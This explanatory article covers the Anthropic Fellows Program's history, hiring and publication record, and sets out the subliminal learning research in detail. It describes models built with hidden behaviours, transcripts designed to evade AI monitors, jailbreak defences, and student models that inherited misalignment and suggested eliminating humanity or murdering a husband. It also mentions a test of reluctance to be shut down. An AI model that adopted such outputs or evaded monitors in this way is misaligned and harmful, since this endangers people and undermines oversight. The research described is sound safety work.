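# Research output and hiring outcomes of the Anthropic Fellows Program

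## What the Anthropic Fellows Program is

The Anthropic Fellows Program is a paid research fellowship for engineers and researchers, most of whom have worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced it in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Each fellow now works full-time for four months on one project, which is meant to produce a paper or other public work. A mentor, usually an Anthropic researcher, proposes the topic and supervises the work. By Anthropic's count, the program had more than 200 fellows between early 2025 and autumn 2026.

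Fellows are not Anthropic employees. They receive a weekly stipend and a separate compute budget for running and training models. They start in cohorts. Since spring 2026 the program has had five subject tracks, which Anthropic calls workstreams, and some of their projects are unrelated to safety.

### The field and its vocabulary

The program began with research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Nearly all of this research now concerns language models, such as Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By predicting text, they can answer questions, write code or operate other software.

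Fine-tuning means training a model further, after its main training, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change the model's tone, skills or willingness to refuse a request. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers read and sometimes alter them to find out how the model arrives at its output.

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study flies or mice to learn about other species. In alignment research, it means a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving users, so they can study how the flaw arises and whether a given method detects or removes it. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any controlled demonstration of how a model might go wrong. Its example is a fellows' project that put 16 existing models from several companies into simulated offices, without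 building a flaw into any of them.

Anthropic listed five research areas for its 2026 safety fellows: model organisms, scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and AI control, mechanistic interpretability, and AI welfare. Scalable oversight means finding ways to keep models helpful and honest even when they outperform the people checking them. Work on adversarial robustness and AI control tries to keep models safe when someone attacks them or they meet unfamiliar situations. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal workings, including its activations. AI welfare deals with the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own that matter morally.

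### Why Anthropic started it

Anthropic gave its reasons for starting the program in the launch announcement. Over the previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and many of the resulting papers had appeared at top venues. Anthropic concluded that technically strong people could speed up its safety work even if they had never done any before. It also believed that many such people wanted to move into the field but did not know how, and that safety research would benefit from a wider range of perspectives. The program made this kind of collaboration regular, with a stipend and an open application. Its output should therefore be compared with the dozen or so projects a year that Anthropic was already completing with outside collaborators.

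In the launch announcement, Anthropic also said it wanted every fellow to finish with a first-author or co-first-author research paper in AI safety. By August 2025 it had relaxed this to "the goal of producing a public output", with a paper submission as the example, and it has used similar wording since. A blog post or a software release can meet the newer goal.

Recruitment was also a purpose of the program, at least from the second round of applications. In the August 2025 posting, Anthropic sought people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic." A month later, it advertised for a program lead whose duties included helping to place successful fellows in full-time jobs at Anthropic and other safety organizations.

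The intended applicant has also changed. Anthropic first aimed the program at mid-career professionals who wanted to switch fields, though anyone could apply. In September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering school was recommending the program to students about to graduate (USC Viterbi, 2026).

### From six months to four

The length of the fellowship has changed twice. The pilot ran for six months. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic cut the guaranteed period to about two months, with a possible extension of four more. Since the 2026 cohorts, the standard term has been four months, again with a possible extension.

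| Date of posting | Length | Start of cohort | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Six months | March 2025 | AI safety |
| August 2025 | About two months, with a possible four more | October 2025 | AI safety |
| January 2026 | Four months | May and July 2026 | AI safety, with a separate posting for AI security |
| April 2026 | Four months | July 20, 2026 | Five workstreams |
| June 2026 | Four months | Late September 2026 | Five workstreams |
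| Autumn 2026 | Four months | January 2027 | Five workstreams |

The two-stage format made the fellowship partly a trial. In August 2025 Anthropic told applicants that an extension would depend on how well the collaboration was going. In its job advertisement for a program lead, it instead cited "progress and performance" and made the new lead responsible for devising the criteria. Fellows in that cohort could therefore have had between two and six months to finish a paper, which makes the cohort hard to compare with later ones, in which everyone gets four months from the start.

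Cohorts have also become more frequent, going from two a year in September 2025 to several a year by January 2026. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article for the technology jobs site Built In, attributes the increase to the program's success. Neither Rumage nor Anthropic explains why the term became shorter.

The cohorts must have grown too. Anthropic had announced five start dates by the time it published its count of more than 200 fellows. If those were the only cohorts, they averaged at least 40 people each, compared with the 10 to 15 planned for the first. The actual sizes are uncertain because Anthropic does not break down the total by cohort or workstream, and some people start between cohorts. The total may also include fellows who joined in late September 2026 and will not finish until January 2027. These fellows are very unlikely to have published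 yet, so including them would affect any percentage calculated from all fellows.

### Applying and matching with a mentor

Anthropic described its selection process in most detail for the October 2025 cohort. Applicants submitted a form naming references, then took a 90-minute Python programming test while Anthropic collected written feedback from those references. They then had a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. Those who passed had a 15-minute conversation about research ideas with a team lead from Alignment Science, one of Anthropic's safety research groups. They also completed a five-hour take-home research project, with a 30-minute review. Anthropic telephoned the references during this last stage. Candidates who missed the deadline for any stage were eliminated. Anthropic aimed to make all its offers by early October.

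A candidate who completed every round spent a little over eight hours on tests and interviews. The early rounds tested programming, and research ability counted only for candidates who passed them. This order suits a program that requires no research background. Anthropic still tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

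For 2026, Anthropic published only an outline of the selection process: an application and reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. Some workstreams add further steps. Applicants must be fluent in Python and free to work full-time. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they must also have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and live in that country during the fellowship. This requirement excludes many people who would otherwise fit Anthropic's stated interest in "promising technical talent - regardless of previous experience". Fellows can use shared workspaces in Berkeley and London or work remotely.

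According to the program lead's job description, Anthropic collects project proposals from its own researchers, asks for comments on them, selects the best, and then matches each fellow with a project and mentor based on the fellow's skills and interests. Anthropic now describes a process that gives fellows more control, in which mentors pitch ideas and each fellow chooses one and shapes the project with the mentor. In both versions, the initial idea usually comes from Anthropic's staff, so it is hard to divide credit for a good paper between the fellow who did most of the work and the mentor who proposed the idea.

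Fellows mostly do this work outside Anthropic's internal systems. They use models that anyone can download, or commercial models through public interfaces, so other researchers can in principle repeat their experiments.

### Constellation's part

Anthropic runs the program with Constellation, an independent nonprofit research center in Berkeley. Constellation brings together people from other nonprofits, universities, companies and government who work on the safety of powerful AI systems. It also has its own fellowship, Astra.

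By January 2026, Constellation was the program's official recruiting partner. It manages applications and interviews, so candidates apply through its website and hear back from a Constellation address. It also runs the Berkeley workspace, which Anthropic's mentors visit. Anthropic's researchers still supply the projects and supervise the fellows.

In June 2026 Anthropic explained that Constellation gives program support only to the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those on "capabilities-focused projects". Capabilities are what a model can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. All applicants still used one portal at that point, but Anthropic was working to separate the two kinds of application in future rounds.

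A third organization has formally employed the fellows. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that an unnamed "third-party talent partner" would employ them. This let fellows receive benefits such as health insurance without joining Anthropic's staff.

### The expansion beyond safety

In January 2026 Anthropic made its first addition to the safety program, a separate security fellowship for people who wanted to use AI to defend software and infrastructure against attack. It asked applicants to choose between the two. Anthropic's March 2026 posting still described a program "designed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent." In April Anthropic made a larger change, announcing that it was expanding the fellowship to other teams because of the safety program's success. It gave the purpose as "to foster AI research and engineering talent."

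Anthropic also broadened its description of a suitable applicant. In March it wanted people who were motivated to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and wished to move into safety research. In April it wanted all applicants to be motivated to make AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole" and to wish to move into AI research of any kind. Concern about catastrophic risk remained a criterion only for the safety workstream.

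The five workstreams are:

- AI safety, which covers the research areas of the original program
- AI security
- ML systems and performance, where ML stands for machine learning
- reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well
- economics and policy

The last of these has changed the most. It was called "Economics & Societal Impacts" in April, and by September USC Viterbi listed it as The Anthropic Institute Fellows, with a focus on economics and policy. For the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic gave it a separate application form, a workspace in San Francisco and a higher stipend than it had offered across the workstreams in June.

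The reinforcement learning workstream departs most clearly from safety research. The project ideas that Anthropic published in June include building training environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts) "to improve Claude models at capabilities that are within your domain of expertise." Others concern the quality of training data and better training algorithms. Fellows who work on these projects help make Anthropic's commercial product more capable. The list also includes environments for safety-related tasks, so readers cannot tell from a project's workstream alone whether it counts as safety research. Applicants can state a preference, but Anthropic considers them for all five workstreams by default, so someone who applies to do safety research may receive an offer for something else.

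The expansion cannot have had much effect on published research so far. The first cohort recruited for all five workstreams began on July 20, 2026, and its four months ended in late November. Nearly everything fellows had published by then must have come from the earlier cohorts, which worked on safety and security.

Anthropic has since opened two related programs. The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until November 22, 2026, adapts the fellowship for professors, company founders and senior engineers, with placements of six weeks to six months. The *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, from October 2026, offers four-month fellowships to specialists in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Unlike fellows in the original program, these specialists use Anthropic's internal tools to evaluate and improve Claude's reasoning in their own fields.

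## Counting what fellows have published

Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to produce a first-author or joint first-author paper, which outsiders could have checked. In machine learning, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work. None of the publication rates Anthropic has given since then shows how many fellows were first authors. It has reported that over 80% of one group of fellows produced papers and that over 65% of a much larger group published something.

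### Two publication rates

Anthropic originally gave the higher figure for the first cohort. In its January 2026 posting, it applied the same figure to "previous cohorts", and it later narrowed the claim to "one of our earlier cohorts". All three statements probably describe the first cohort, because the percentage never changed. The second cohort had begun only in October 2025, so few of its members could have finished a paper by January.

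The first cohort was also small. If it had the 10 to 15 people Anthropic planned for, "over 80%" means at least nine out of 10 or 13 out of 15, and a single fellow would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Even in this cohort, one or two fellows had apparently produced no paper.

The lower figure dates from autumn 2026, when Anthropic reported that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows, or at least 130 people, had "published work from their fellowship."

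The difference between 80% and 65% does not by itself show that later fellows were less productive, because one figure is for papers produced and the other is for published work. A finished but unreleased draft would count only as a paper produced, and a blog post or software tool would count only as published work. Anthropic's examples of published work include Petri, a software tool for testing how models behave.

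Later fellows have also had less time to publish. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports research from the summer of 2025, but the post did not appear until February 2026. Fellows who started in July 2026 were at most three months into their projects when Anthropic announced the 65% figure.

If there were exactly 200 fellows, 130 of whom had published, and 40 of the 200 had started in late September 2026, too recently to publish, then the rate among the other 160 would be 81%, about the same as for the first cohort. But if another 40 had started in July and none of them had published either, only 120 fellows would remain, fewer than the 130 who had published. So either some of the July group published very quickly, the recent cohorts were smaller than assumed here, or Anthropic left recent starters out of its percentage. In the last case, lack of time would explain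 much less of the difference between the overall rate and the first cohort's.

Fellows often write papers together, so neither rate shows how many papers they published. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025), which describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, has 14 authors, six of whom were fellows. It could add six people to Anthropic's total. Under the original target, it would count only for the first author, Aryo Pradipta Gema, because the post names no joint first authors. Alexander Hägele, the second author, met the target later with *The Hot Mess of AI*.

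### A count from the Alignment Science Blog

For a full list of fellows' projects, Anthropic refers readers to its Alignment Science Blog, where its alignment researchers post their work. The blog's index does not show which posts came from fellows, so a reader has to open each post and check the authors' affiliations.

The count below includes every post whose first author was a fellow, according to the affiliation on the post or, if the post gives none, on the accompanying paper. A post with joint first authors counts once, and recruiting notices don't count.

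Anthropic put 37 research posts on the blog between July 2025 and July 2026, and at least two more in August 2026, for a total of at least 39. The August posts include TASTE, a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals, and Anthropic's report on AI agents that try to correct alignment failures in other models.

At least eight of the 39 have a fellow as first author. Two of these date from July 2025: the inverse scaling post and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which is about how one model can pick up another's traits from unrelated data. Two more appeared that October. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether openly asking for a bad habit during training can stop a model from learning it. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compares how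 models from four companies behave when their written guidelines conflict.

The other four, all from 2026, are *The Hot Mess of AI*, TASTE, and two posts on training and auditing. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the guidelines the models were meant to follow. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors for testing auditing methods. The *AuditBench* post gives no affiliations, but the paper lists the Fellows Program first.

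At least three posts had other first authors: *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025), *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) and *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026).

That leaves 28 posts unclassified. The 11 classified posts include several of the program's best-known projects, so they are not a random sample, and their eight-to-three ratio can't be used to estimate the ratio among the rest. Eight is a minimum for the full set of 39 posts.

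The minimum also depends on the counting rule. Anthropic lists SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts designed to slip past AI monitoring systems, among the work its fellows published. It also credits the program with Petri, and it describes its work on automated alignment research, in which AI agents ran experiments on an open problem, as an "Anthropic Fellows study". A rule based on Anthropic's credits would include all three, regardless of first author. A broader rule would also include later papers by former fellows. Minh Le, who was joint first author of *Subliminal Learning* with Alex Cloud, is a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, and Cloud worked on the study of saboteurs.

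| Rule for counting a post | Minimum, out of at least 39 | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| The post itself identifies its first author as a fellow | 7 | |
| As above, but the paper's affiliations also count | 8 | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| As above, plus other work that Anthropic credits to the program | 11 | Petri, SLEIGHT-Bench, automated alignment research |
| As above, plus posts with a former fellow among the authors | 13 | Kutasov and colleagues; Treutlein and colleagues |

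The last rule is too broad for measuring what the program produced, because it includes work that people did after their fellowships.

Readers cannot confirm the 65% figure from the blog either. The seven posts in the first row name 13 different fellows, about a tenth of the 130 or more whom Anthropic counts as published. The others must have published elsewhere or appeared on posts outside this group. Some certainly published elsewhere, since two projects that Anthropic often cites, on attacking smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and on tracing a model's internal computations, are missing from the blog's index. Checking the rate would require a list of all fellows and their publications.

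### The claim about most of the team's papers

In a September 2025 advertisement for a program lead, Anthropic made the larger claim that the Fellows Program "and similar programs" had led to most of the Alignment Science team's recent papers and new hires.

In July and August 2025, the last two full months before the advertisement, five research posts appeared on the blog, and two of them had fellows as first authors. A stricter definition of a paper might exclude one of the other three, which reported on Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other's models, and that would make the count two out of four. Five posts are too few to show whether fellows were first authors on close to a majority of papers.

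Over the longer period, a majority would be at least 20 of the 39 posts. If eight came from fellows, at least 12 of the 28 unclassified posts would also have to come from fellows or similar programs. That is possible, so the posts are consistent with Anthropic's claim.

But the claim is weak evidence about the Fellows Program alone. "Similar programs" would include MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a separate program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. "Led to" could include papers to which a fellow contributed only a little. When Anthropic published the advertisement, the Fellows Program had also had only one cohort, of perhaps a dozen people. The claim is better evidence of how much the team relied on outside researchers in general.

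### Who gets the credit

Some papers belong to more than one program. For example, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces*, by Minder and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, lists both the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS. Both programs can reasonably claim the paper, but adding their totals together counts it twice.

Wichers and colleagues describe their inoculation prompting paper as research from the Fellows Program. The first two authors were fellows, and the next five were MATS scholars. Counting papers by first author would credit the whole paper to the Fellows Program, although more of its authors came from MATS.

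Anthropic itself has been inconsistent about which programs it credits for the testing tool Petri. *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's post about an update to the tool, attributes its development to both MATS and the Fellows Program. When Anthropic announced that it was donating Petri, it mentioned only the Fellows Program.

One alternative is fractional counting, which gives every author an equal share of a paper. Fellows hold 16 of the 51 author places on the seven posts whose author lines identify them, and their shares add up to about 2.2 papers instead of seven. This method undervalues the fellows' work, because someone who ran the experiments for months gets no more credit than an adviser. The first-author rule favors fellows, since a mentor usually proposed the project. For judging the program, it seems fairer to keep the first-author rule and note where another program contributed.

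One of Anthropic's examples of fellows' work appears to be older than the program. In its autumn 2026 announcement, Anthropic credits a fellow with a "rapid response" method that uses a handful of examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Anthropic describes the method as a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for models that might help someone build dangerous weapons.

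Anthropic dates this jailbreak work to a year before the smart-contract project, which it was already citing in a posting with a deadline of January 12, 2026. The jailbreak work should therefore date from January 2025 at the latest, before the first fellows started in March 2025. Anthropic almost certainly means *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples*, which matches in name, method and date. Anthropic posted that paper in November 2024, a month before it announced the program.

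The researcher may have become a fellow later, or Anthropic may be using "fellow" loosely for an earlier collaborator. A fellow may also have adapted the method for ASL-3 in 2025, but Anthropic cites no separate paper on that. The November 2024 paper does not belong in a count of the program's output.

### What a count leaves out

A count gives every post the same weight. Anthropic says it uses the blog partly for research notes and early findings that do not merit a full publication, but some posts accompany long papers, a few of which have since passed peer review. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, for example, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, five months after the blog post. Counting only peer-reviewed work would be stricter but would miss most of what fellows finished in 2026. Citation counts also favor older work, since a paper from July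 2025 has had over a year longer to be cited than one from August 2026.

Use by other people may be a better sign of value, especially for software. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had used Petri in its research by January 2026. Anthropic has also used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues included it among the auditing tools they compared. Petri has probably had more practical effect than most posts on the blog, but each counts once in the total.

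A count also does not measure how much of the work is about safety. Gema and colleagues used four kinds of task. Three test ordinary reasoning, such as counting objects while ignoring irrelevant details, and the fourth covers risks from advanced AI, including whether a model expresses reluctance to be shut down. A reader could reasonably classify the paper as safety research or as general research on how models reason.

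### How far experts agree about good research

One fellow's project suggests that it is harder than it sounds to solve this problem by asking experts which projects were good. In *TASTE* ("The AI Safety Taste Evaluation"), Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals, then tested whether AI models could predict the researchers' preferences. Hasan Baig was the fellow, and Joren and Benton work at Anthropic.

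Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had presented in the Fellows Program, from what they call its late 2025 and early 2026 cohorts. They gave these to Claude Opus 4.6, which worked backwards to questions that might have prompted each one. After discarding poor questions and writing some of their own, they had 45. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all. The experts never rated the original 93 proposals, so the results show how well experts agree about proposals written by a model, not how good the fellows' own ideas were.

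Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, rated the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three proposals on a scale from 1 (something a typical language model might write) to 5 (the work of a full-time safety researcher) and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for rating 15 proposals and an hour for discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal.

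They measured agreement by checking how often researchers from the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion, preferred the same proposal. Guessing would give 50%. Discussion did not help overall: the researchers agreed 53% of the time before it and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when the first researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. That result comes from 65 comparisons, fewer than a fifth of the total.

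The benchmark keeps only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. Without that limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. The final set has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues put human agreement on these pairs at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team picked one outside researcher's score at random for each proposal and checked which had the higher score. They could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

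Experienced researchers agreed about three-quarters of the time when one of them was sure and saw a wide gap between proposals, but hardly more often than chance over the full set. Finished papers should be easier to judge because they have results to examine. Still, one expert's ranking of the fellows' projects would be weak evidence, particularly if it came from a quick reading.

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest among the 19 AI models compared as of August 2026, but it did worse than the researchers. It matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and on 48% when set to reason only briefly. The other models' scores were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

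The models struggled partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The comparison with humans is also uneven because the researchers had discussed their scores with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

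## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated training data

Companies often use distillation, which means training one language model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), usually to get a cheaper model with similar abilities. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait. In their main example, a teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too.

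Cloud and his joint first author, Minh Le, were both fellows. Much of the rest of the team came from outside Anthropic. James Chua, Jan Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Owain Evans have all worked at Truthful AI, a Berkeley research group that Evans directs. Evans is also at UC Berkeley, and Sztyber-Betley is also at Warsaw University of Technology. Judging by the order of authors, the most likely mentors are Evans, the last author, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. If so, Truthful AI deserves a good part of the credit for supervising one of the program's best-known papers.

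*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026. In at least 16 papers from April to November 2026, other researchers test the effect, try to explain it or build on it.

### How the experiment works

The procedure has five steps. Some details below come from *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), a University of Zurich study that reused the original code.

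1. Researchers give a model a trait. The simplest way is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The owl prompt told the model that it loved owls, thought about them all the time and should let this show in its answers. Fine-tuning the teacher also works.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers. A typical request lists a few three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more. In the Zurich study, each teacher wrote 30,000 answers.
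3. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format. The Zurich team then kept 10,000 answers per teacher.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these answers. This copy, the student, never sees the owl prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, in 50 different wordings, and count how often it names the owl.

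A second student, the control, gets the same training, but its numbers come from a model with no owl prompt. Fine-tuning on numbers could change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to owls, so comparing the two students shows how much of the change is due to the teacher's trait.

In the main experiment, the teacher and student were both copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the same two figures for favorite animals and favorite trees.

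Cloud and colleagues also tested a harmful trait, using a misaligned teacher that tended to give harmful answers. For this experiment, they also removed numbers with negative associations from the training data, but the student still became misaligned. It proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. It recommended that a user murder her husband in his sleep after she said she had had enough of him.

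The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to math problems. These tests are more realistic, because developers train models on code and reasoning written by other models. A company could therefore pass a fault from one model to its successors without anyone seeing it in the data. Oskar Hollinsworth of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that at the largest companies he expected accidents of this kind more than deliberate misuse.

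### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1 but not to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. This is the main evidence that the signal is specific to a model and does not lie in what the numbers mean, because any capable model should be able to pick up a coded reference to owls in the numbers.

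An independent test supports the same conclusion. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how a trait such as a love of cats shifts a model's activations, then applied that shift to a model and tested how well the model predicted numbers written by a teacher with the trait. The shift made Qwen better at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher, but the equivalent shift in OLMo, another openly available model, made OLMo worse at predicting them.

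However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models and cites a similar result from Schrodi and colleagues. Cloud and colleagues also write in their *Nature* abstract that teacher and student must have the same or "behaviourally matched" base models, which is slightly looser than requiring the same model. Overall, transfer seems to be strongest between models with a common origin and to usually fail without one.

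### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the result less surprising. It concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does at some task. A gradient step is a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

In the theorem, the teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on any loss, such as one that rewards liking owls. The student then takes one small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step also lowers the loss the teacher was trained on, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

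The reasoning is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, L the teacher's loss and ε a small number. The teacher's step is

t = −ε∇L(θ₀).

On an input x, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J(x)t, where J(x) is the matrix showing how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, with step size η, its first step is approximately

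s = η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)t,

averaged over the inputs it trains on. The overlap between the two steps is then

s · t = η × average of ‖J(x)t‖².

The overlap is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, and the student never steps away from the teacher. Since L falls fastest in the direction of t, any step with a positive component along t reduces L for the student too. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on the chosen inputs. Cross-entropy, the loss normally used for language models, adds a weighting matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the overlap still cannot be negative.

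The argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The same matrix J can then describe both models, and the teacher's trait is the only difference the student has to correct. A student that started from other weights would also be correcting unrelated differences, and its step would not be guaranteed to overlap with the teacher's.

The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, because once the teacher has moved far from the starting point, the student's later steps need not stay aligned. A bigger change in the teacher makes the signal clearer at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of it. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the teacher's preference there came from a prompt, not from a change to its weights.

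### The handwritten-digit experiment

To illustrate the theorem, Cloud and colleagues used a small network and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit, and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs. The extra outputs still changed because they depended on the same inner layers.

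The student started from the same random weights as the teacher. It was trained only on images of random noise, to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Its training included no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit outputs, yet it acquired some of the teacher's ability to recognize real digits. Matching the extra outputs shifted the student's inner layers in the same direction as the teacher's, which also improved the student's own digit outputs.

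This student took many training steps, a case the theorem does not cover. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds to see whether the two directions stay aligned during training, and concluded that lasting alignment is part of the cause of subliminal learning.

The *Nature* version added a digit experiment in which the trait passed between networks with different starting weights. The theorem does not cover this case, but the experiment used only a very small network. The revision also added replications on Google's Gemma models and reported that misalignment passed through both code and reasoning.

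### What the filters could have missed

The filter for number sequences mostly checked format, so it could not have removed a subtle preference for certain numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues looked for one by training a simple classifier to tell sequences written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Both sets favored the same numbers, such as 123 and 678, and no particular number was linked to pandas.

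The data must differ somehow between teachers with different preferences, or the student would have nothing to learn from. Schrodi and colleagues traced the difference to a few "divergence tokens", positions where those teachers would have written different tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model handles at one time, here a number or a digit. Hiding the divergence tokens from the student during training eliminated the effect.

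An experiment with no teacher model also suggests that numbers can instill a trait without carrying hidden meaning. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) generated lists of truly random numbers. They calculated how far each number would push a small Llama model, made by Meta, towards naming elephants, then excluded the least favorable 27% from training. After training, the model named elephants 80% of the time, up from 17%. Excluding numbers at random instead had almost no effect. The useful numbers varied between models, and even between training runs with different random seeds. Long and Paulo call this a preliminary note, but a filter for meaning would probably have found nothing to remove.

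Filters are less reassuring when the data consist of ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues had teacher models with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answer everyday questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject and used a language model told what to look for to remove subtler hints. The preference still passed to other model families, an effect they call phantom transfer. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the remaining text contained faint traces of the preference, which people and models could often spot. The code and reasoning experiments may therefore mix subliminal learning with leftover hints, while the number experiments are much cleaner evidence of subliminal learning.

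### How well the result has held up

Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models and never disclosed the training method it used. Replications have used smaller models with downloadable weights, and their results vary considerably.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Strong in the original paper; no longer testable |
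| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | Strong for some animals; the main model for follow-up work |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | Present but weaker than in Qwen, according to van der Weijden and colleagues and Blank and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Absent in one study, present for some traits in Blank and colleagues |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | Almost absent, according to van der Weijden and colleagues |

The effect also varies by trait, and was larger for politicians than for animals in experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with 0.06% for the control. But it became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. In the animal experiments, training also reduced the share of answers that properly named one animal from about 99%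 to about 50%, so some reported rates may understate the transfer. Feng and colleagues recommend also counting how often the animal appears in unrelated answers, such as short stories.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago raised the strongest objection. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they argued that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training shortcut. LoRA keeps a model's original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to them, so that the new weights are W₀ + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how complex the addition can be, and α sets its scale. They found that trait transfer peaked at intermediate ranks, disappeared when they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning), and did not occur in Llama 3.1.

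They also found that the transfer of traits depended heavily on context. Qwen normally named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training with its default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in at most 19.9% when the prompt introduced it as ChatGPT. Switching on the trained additions only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt restored most of the effect.

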